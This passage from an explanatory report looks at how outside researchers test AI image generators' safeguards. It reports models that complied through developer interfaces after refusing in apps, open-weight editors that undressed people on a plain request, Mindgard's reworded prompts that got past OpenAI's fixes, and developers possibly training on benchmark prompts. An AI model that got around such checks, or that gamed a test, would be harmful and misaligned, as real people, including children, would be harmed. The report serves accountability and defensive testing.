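The most useful result came from comparing the same model's behavior in consumer apps and developer interfaces. ChatGPT and the design tool Recraft refused to make identity documents showing children in their consumer apps, but both complied when testers sent the same requests through the developer interfaces. Gemini, Grok and Google's Imagen 4 Ultra made such documents even in their ordinary apps. Testing only one route would have missed either ChatGPT's failure in the developer interface or the difference between its app and Gemini's.

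An ordinary account can also reveal whether a product treats children differently, as Common Sense Media's tests of Grok with teenagers' accounts did.

### Requests to undress people

AI Forensics tested open-weight models by sending one undisguised request to the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The request asked for a topless version of the person in a photo. Seven complied, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. AI Forensics contrasted these models with ChatGPT and Gemini, which have safeguards against such requests.

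The organisation also set up its own image-editing pages on Hugging Face, which recorded people's requests but generated no images. In seven days, the pages received more than 1,000 prompts and uploaded photos. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress someone, or about six in ten of all requests. Nearly all the people targeted were women, and almost 7% of the requests involved children.

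These shares describe visitors to one kind of page on one site, and people who want a sexual picture may go there because ChatGPT has refused them. But they show that a plain request is a realistic test. A study that Google released in July also suggests this. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reports that 20% of the respondents who admitted making AI nudes said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. Some of them would probably give up after a refusal. A generator that blocks plain requests can therefore prevent harm even if a determined attacker can get past its checks.

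### Academic benchmarks and demographic bias

Academic researchers usually test models on a published set of prompts so others can repeat the work. *A Safety Report*, from January 2026, put seven models, including two image generators, through a common programme of tests. On T2ISafety, a benchmark for image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time.

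Both rates are far below the 98% or more that OpenAI's figures imply for its own products, but the tests used different prompts and a different standard for a safe picture, and the researchers did not test OpenAI's image generator. The 12-point gap between Google and ByteDance is more informative than either rate alone. Google has since released Nano Banana 2 and 2.1, so that comparison may no longer hold.

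Developers can train on a published benchmark's prompts, deliberately or by accident, which makes a good score less meaningful. The Transparency Index covers whether companies disclose how much their training data overlaps with their tests, and none of the 13 companies did.

A single picture can't reveal demographic bias, so testers have to give the model the same prompt many times and count who appears. For example, 98 men in 100 pictures of chief executives would show a clear pattern. OpenAI used this method in 2025 to compare DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's generator.

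Outsiders could check such a result with only 400 pictures, enough to estimate any group's share to within about five percentage points. They would need to test both the consumer app and the developer interface, because prompt rewriting can change who appears. They would also have to judge people's race or sex by appearance, which is unreliable for some individuals but can still reveal a large difference between two models.

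### Why outside tests and OpenAI's tests disagree

The AI security company White Circle found in autumn 2026 that newer models failed to block nudity more often than their predecessors, according to EURweb. The failure rate was 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. By contrast, OpenAI had concluded in September that its Images 2.5 models generally did as well as Images 2.0 or better. In OpenAI's results, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare.

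The conflict is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's result seems to rest on only two unsafe pictures from Flare and four from Images 2.0. Even if Flare's true failure rate were twice that of Images 2.0, a result at least this favourable to Flare would occur by chance about one time in ten.

OpenAI also used a fixed set of its own prompts, while White Circle looked for weaknesses. A new model could do better on a test like OpenAI's and worse on one like White Circle's without either result being wrong.

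The scoring rules differ too. White Circle counted an attempt as a failure if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules. Suppose a model produces a forbidden picture with probability q. If the three pictures are always alike, the failure rate is q. If they are independent, it is

1 − (1 − q)³

With q at 3.3%, the failure rate could be from 3.3% to 9.6%, depending on how much the pictures vary. Flare's 7.8% falls within this range, so in theory Flare might produce forbidden pictures no more often than its predecessor and fail more only because its pictures vary more. That would require the old model to give nearly the same result each time and Flare to give very different results. Greater variety seems unlikely to explain the increases at both OpenAI and Google.

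The two companies may also disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, OpenAI might accept a painted nude that White Circle would count as a failure.

Another possible cause is how each group accessed the model. White Circle used the developer interface, according to Infobae, while OpenAI tested its safeguards as a complete system. If OpenAI now relies more on checks that run before a request reaches the image model, and some of those checks are missing from the developer interface, Flare would look worse there than in ChatGPT. Weaker checks in the interface would not explain the increase on their own, because they would also have raised the older model's failure rate.

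According to Watson, White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including harmful ones, or that developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguarding them. White Circle has not shown that either explanation is correct. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by running White Circle's prompts on both generations of its model, in ChatGPT and through the developer interface, and scoring the results both ways.

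### Outside scrutiny of Apple

Outsiders have closely examined Private Cloud Compute, the server system Apple uses for AI requests too demanding for its devices, but mainly to test whether it protects users' privacy. Apple lets researchers run the server software on their own computers and check that it matches what runs in the cloud.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out how Apple's devices communicate with Private Cloud Compute servers. They confirmed that the devices use Apple's published privacy protocol but found several departures from its documentation. For example, a token meant for only one request worked two to five times.

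The researchers also found a way to send their own questions to Apple's language model, which has no public developer interface. The model scored somewhat lower on a standard knowledge test than Apple had claimed. Its answers to moral dilemmas and racial bias tests differed from those of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

None of this covers Apple's image safeguards. On the version of macOS that Dittmar and colleagues checked, Image Playground and custom emoji ran on the computer, not in the cloud. The researchers finished their experiments in March 2026, three months before Apple announced ADM 3 Cloud, which generates images on Apple's servers.

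Another audit, *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), used only documents to assess privacy controls at Apple, Google and Microsoft. Both authors work for Google, which competes with Apple, although they also assessed a Google system. They rated each control from level 0 to level 3, with a maximum of level 1 if the company only asserted that it had the control. They recorded missing evidence as "undetermined" rather than 0.

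The Transparency Index gives no points for missing information, which makes sense because it measures disclosure. Chung and Badhe's approach is fairer for judging whether a safeguard works. By that standard, the quality of Apple's image safeguards is undetermined, since neither Apple nor anyone else appears to have published a test of them.

Testing Image Playground by hand would be slow. But if Apple's privacy design really prevents it from linking requests to a person, Apple would have trouble recognising a tester's account and treating it more strictly than a customer's.

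### How developers respond

Developers have often been slow to respond to outside findings. Mindgard told OpenAI about its harmless-looking ChatGPT prompt in May 2026 and received only an automated reply, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard believes OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the change.

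OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the prompt still got around them. Mindgard had also previously shown that ChatGPT could put real people's faces on nude bodies. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made using another method.

OpenAI and Google initially did not answer Ars Technica's questions about White Circle's results. Google did tell the Transparency Index team that it withholds some information because details of its training data could help people plant harmful material in that data, and figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets. These reasons concern how Google builds its models and don't apply to the share of forbidden pictures that get past its checks.

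### Proposals for outside testing

White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent tests. He argues that the companies building these systems now evaluate their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. His colleague Dmitrii Kharlapenko points out that there are no agreed minimum standards for testing how well image generators resist attacks.

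A law that required tests without such standards could achieve little, because a developer could hire a friendly tester and choose easy prompts. A useful standard would specify at least which version of the product to test, how to access it, how many images to generate per prompt and what counts as a failure. It would also need some secret prompts that change regularly, and a limit on how often the product may refuse acceptable requests.

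White Circle, Mindgard and AI or Not all sell security or detection services, and alarming results help them find customers. Developers benefit from reassuring results. A public body, or a tester paid from a fund that all developers pay into, would have less reason to favour either result.

AI Forensics also wants Hugging Face to filter prompts and scan generated images on the pages where visitors can try open-weight models. These checks could protect many casual users even when a model's developer has added no safeguards, but they would not affect people who download the model and run it themselves.

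Researchers also need protection, because testing a generator's safeguards usually means breaking its terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who do such research in good faith. The Transparency Index awards a point for disclosing a safe harbour policy. Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek earned no points in the group of questions that includes this one, so none of them had disclosed an adequate policy.

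Cost is a smaller obstacle, but testing thousands of prompts can be expensive. Of the eight image developers in the Index, only Google and Meta disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits for the developer interface.

A safe harbour could attract people who make abusive pictures and call it research. Companies could limit it to testers who register, report failures privately first and use photos only of people who have agreed. Reuters' reporters, for example, used pictures of themselves when they tested Grok. But a company cannot exempt anyone from criminal law, so tests for sexual images of children would still need permission from the state, as the British government proposed in 2025.
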